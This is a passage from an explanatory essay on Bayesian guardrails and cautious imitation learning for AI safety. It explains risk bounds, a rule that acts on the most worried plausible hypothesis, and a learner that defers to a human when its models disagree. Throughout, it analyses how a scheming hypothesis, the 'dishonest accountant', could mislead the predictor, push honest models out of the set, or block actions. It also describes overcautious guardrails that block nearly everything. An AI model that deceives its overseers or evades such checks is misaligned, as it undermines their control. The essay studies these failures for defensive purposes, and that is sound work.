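| $10^{-12}$ | 10 | 1 in 100 billion |
| $10^{-12}$ | $10^{6}$ | 1 in a million |
| $10^{-4}$ | 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| $10^{-4}$ | $10^{4}$ | 1, so the bound is useless |

Nobody can compute either quantity for a real network, so the argument depends on reasons to expect them to be small. For $R_{\text{shell}}$, Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to misjudge 100 exchanges with each of 100 users. If a predictor had an independent 1 per cent chance of making each error, the chance of it making all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$. They say this is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But if one predictor in a billion had a single flaw that produced all the errors, $R_{\text{shell}}$ would be at least $10^{-9}$,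 and a $C_{\text{bad}}$ of a million would raise the limit to 1 in 1,000.

The argument for a small $C_{\text{bad}}$ is that training has no signal that points towards dangerous predictors. Training could still favour them if danger happened to correlate with something it responds to, such as the size of the network's adjustments. Bengio and colleagues suggest training many networks and searching for dangerous ones with similar losses. This search could refute the claim that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small by finding many such networks, but it could not prove the claim.

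### When the target contains the agent

The argument so far treats the exact posterior as the right answer. In the fund example, the exact posterior was 0.82 and the honest estimate was 0.3. Training loss is zero at 0.82, so further training would push a network that answered 0.3 towards the accountant's lie.

Consequence invariance can't prevent this. Bengio and colleagues prove that the exact posterior is always consequence-invariant, but the proof uses only the fixed data and the symmetries of the prior, so it also applies to a posterior full of scheming agents. The accountant still has a stake in the sale even if the predictor has none.

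The paper considers a posterior that explains its data through "a hidden strategic actor". It argues in part that such a posterior can model a malicious agent without being one. If that explanation came to dominate, people could discover it by asking the predictor to explain the data. The posterior would also predict the harm the agent was going to do, which would make the guardrail more cautious.

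This reply is good when the hypothesis describes the harm. If the leading hypothesis is that a bank's treasurer is secretly emptying the vault, the predictor gives a high probability of failure and the guardrail reacts. But the informed accountant's hypothesis takes its answers from what he writes, and he writes that the company is sound and that releasing the forecast will hurt nobody. A hypothesis that predicted the fund's losses wouldn't be malign. Asking for explanations seems more promising, since an auditor might notice that a forecast depends on the accountant's word, but the auditor might also find that reasonable because the accountant has been right about every past quarter.

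The safety argument therefore rests on its separate assumption that the exact posterior is safe to use behind the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues point out that many small risks can add up, even if each released answer is safe enough alone. If each release may raise the log-odds of a disaster by 0.1 and the increases add, a hundred releases could raise a risk of one in a million to about 2 per cent. They suggest giving the system a fixed risk budget to divide among its releases.

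A budget works only if the system measures the risk accurately, but the formal definition of danger uses the posterior's own probabilities. If the posterior correctly predicts that its answers are harmful, predictors very close to it will probably be dangerous too, so $R_{\text{shell}}$ could be close to 1 and the bound would give no useful guarantee. If the accountant writes the harm estimates, the posterior formally satisfies the condition and the bound holds, but the fund still loses its money.

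Bengio and colleagues leave open whether the posterior reflects the relevant hazards. They also exclude several related problems from the argument, including data or priors that someone has engineered to steer the predictor, ordinary mistakes from too little data, and interactions between several predictors. They expect that under a broad prior, mechanisms able to support a difficult harmful plan would take up little of the hypothesis space. Christiano argues otherwise for the universal prior, and even a small share can grow as data arrive, as the dishonest accountant's did. The 2026 argument gives reasons to think that training won't add a schemer to the posterior, but it offers much less protection against one already there.

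### Acting on the most worried hypothesis

When a predictor averages its hypotheses' estimates, the hypothesis with the most weight can dominate the result. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a guardrail that uses the highest plausible estimate of risk instead. They compare it to a committee of experts, one of whom has the correct theory, although nobody knows which. If the committee takes the highest risk that any member predicts, it can't underestimate the true risk.

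In practice some members deserve no attention, so the guardrail needs a rule for whom to count. It ranks hypotheses by posterior weight, $w_1 \ge w_2 \ge \dots$, and keeps hypothesis $n$ if

$$w_n \ge \alpha\,(w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_n).$$

A smaller $\alpha$ lets in more hypotheses, and the guardrail acts on the highest probability of harm that any of them assigns. For the fund, the harm is that the company can't pay its debts in five years. The accountant assigns this a probability of 0.05, and the honest hypothesis assigns it 0.70.

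| Weight of the honest hypothesis | Ordinary average | Cautious estimate, $\alpha = 0.1$ | Cautious estimate, $\alpha = 0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 0.0005 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

In the top row, the accountant has four times the weight of the honest hypothesis and knows exactly what the fund plans to do, but he can't hide the risk. In the bottom row, the honest hypothesis is no longer in the set, and the guardrail does no better than an average.

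The guarantee is that if the true hypothesis starts with prior weight $w$, and $\alpha$ is less than $\delta w$, it stays in the set for good with probability at least $1-\delta$. This is because a hypothesis that really generated the data can lose much of its weight only through bad luck. If it starts at 0.2, the chance that it ever falls below 0.002 is at most 1 per cent, whatever the agents inside rival hypotheses know. The accountant can match the true hypothesis's predictions on checked queries, but he can do better only by chance.

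For independent observations from an unchanging source, Bengio and colleagues also prove a version without $\alpha$. This version uses the hypothesis with the largest product of posterior weight and predicted harm. After enough data, this hypothesis never underestimates the risk, but the theorem gives no bound on how much data is enough.

Under a length-based prior, the guarantee requires a very wide set of hypotheses. If the true hypothesis takes 1,000 bits, its prior weight is about $10^{-301}$, and 99 per cent confidence requires an $\alpha$ of about $10^{-303}$. A set that wide could include hypotheses on which almost any action leads to disaster. It also gives malign agents a new way to block actions, because an agent who wants to stop a purchase needs only enough weight to enter the set and predict a catastrophe. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem and suggest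 that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might help.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simple game in which an agent repeatedly chooses among ten actions and learns how much reward each one gives. If a reward exceeds a threshold, an explosion ends the game. The agent has 1,024 hypotheses about how rewards work, and each version of the guardrail was tested in 10,000 games. With $\alpha$ near 0, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With $\alpha$ near 1, it rarely blocked anything, and explosions were frequent. Intermediate values performed about as well as an ordinary average, sometimes a little better and sometimes worse. No hypothesis in the game contained an agent, so the test shows how much reward is lost to caution but not how well caution works against deception.

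Another problem arises when two hypotheses agree about everything observed so far, but one counts harm when it happens and the other when somebody records it. While the records are correct, no data can distinguish them, so their relative weights never change. "What is true" and "whatever the accountant concludes" form a similar pair. With the ten-bit difference assumed earlier, the guardrail needs an $\alpha$ below about 0.001 to keep the honest rule, and the first false record that nobody corrects will count as evidence against that rule. Bengio and colleagues point out that a system with both hypotheses in its set could try to avoid that first false record, if the honest hypothesis treats tampering with the records as harm.

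### Asking when the leading hypotheses disagree

A guardrail that blocks an action often never learns whether the warning was justified. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a system that defers to a person instead of blocking. It learns to imitate her, using hypotheses that model how she chooses. It selects the leading models by the same rule as the cautious guardrail, then takes each action with the lowest probability that any leading model assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the system leaves the choice to her.

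Suppose the fund wants to know what its most trusted adviser would say about the company. The true model of her assigns probability 0.3 to "safe", while the accountant's model, also in the set, assigns it 0.95. The lowest probabilities are 0.3 for "safe" and 0.05 for "unsafe", so the system asks her with the remaining probability, 0.65. With two models, this equals the total variation distance between them, so a large deviation is very likely to prompt a question.

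The adviser can answer immediately because she only has to know what she would advise, not whether the company will survive five years. The fund can check the accountant's claim about her advice whenever the models disagree, whereas it couldn't check his five-year forecast in time. On these figures, his model loses about 2.2 bits on average each time the system queries her.

Until the false model drops out, the system ends up saying "safe" with probability 0.3 + 0.65 × 0.3 = 0.495, which is higher than the adviser's own probability but much lower than the 0.82 a weighted average would give. If the adviser would never call such a company safe, the system won't either, provided the true model is among the leaders.

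Cohen and colleagues prove that the true model stays permanently in the set of highest-weighted models with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w$, where $w$ is its prior weight. If $w$ is 0.01 and $\alpha$ is 0.0001, that probability is at least 99 per cent. If $\alpha$ is 0.02 and $w$ is unchanged, the formula guarantees nothing. Suppose the true model's weight has fallen to 0.005, the accountant's model has the other 0.995, and $\alpha$ is 0.01. The set then contains only the accountant's model, so there can be no disagreement within it, and the system stops querying and outputs "safe" 95 per cent of the time.

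In an experiment that illustrates the method, a travel agent chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. Each recommendation consists of four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star, and a client leaves if the recommendations clearly stop matching the client's tastes. The imitator starts with about half a million models of the agent and sets $\alpha$ at $10^{-14}$. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, no client left, and the imitator asked the agent 487 times on average, or for about 4 per cent of the recommendations that the clients needed.

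The proven limit on asking is far weaker than this result. If $\theta_t$ is the probability of asking at step $t$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible actions, then

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t \theta_t^3\Bigr] \le |\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\,(24/w + 12).$$

If all the models start with equal weight, the right-hand side is about $2 \times 10^{50}$ for the travel agent. The theorem shows that asking becomes rarer over time, but the fund can't use it to estimate how many calls its adviser should expect. Cohen and colleagues don't know whether a better bound is possible.

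They also prove that an event that is extremely unlikely when the person acts remains unlikely when the imitator acts, if the world reacts to an action in the same way whoever chose it. This protection strengthens only slowly as the event becomes rarer, and the system is only about as safe as the person it imitates. An adviser asked to approve a plan from a much more capable AI may approve a dangerous one because she doesn't understand it.

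Both the cautious guardrail and the imitator assume that one of their hypotheses is exactly right. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic in many settings, because any model of a person will differ from the person. If every honest model is only an approximation, an agent who understands the adviser slightly better can gain weight relative to all of them without lying. An advantage of 0.1 bits per observation becomes 20 bits after 200 observations, which reduces an honest model's relative weight by a factor of about a million. With $\alpha$ at 0.0001, an honest model that started with the same weight as the agent's would have dropped out of the set by then.
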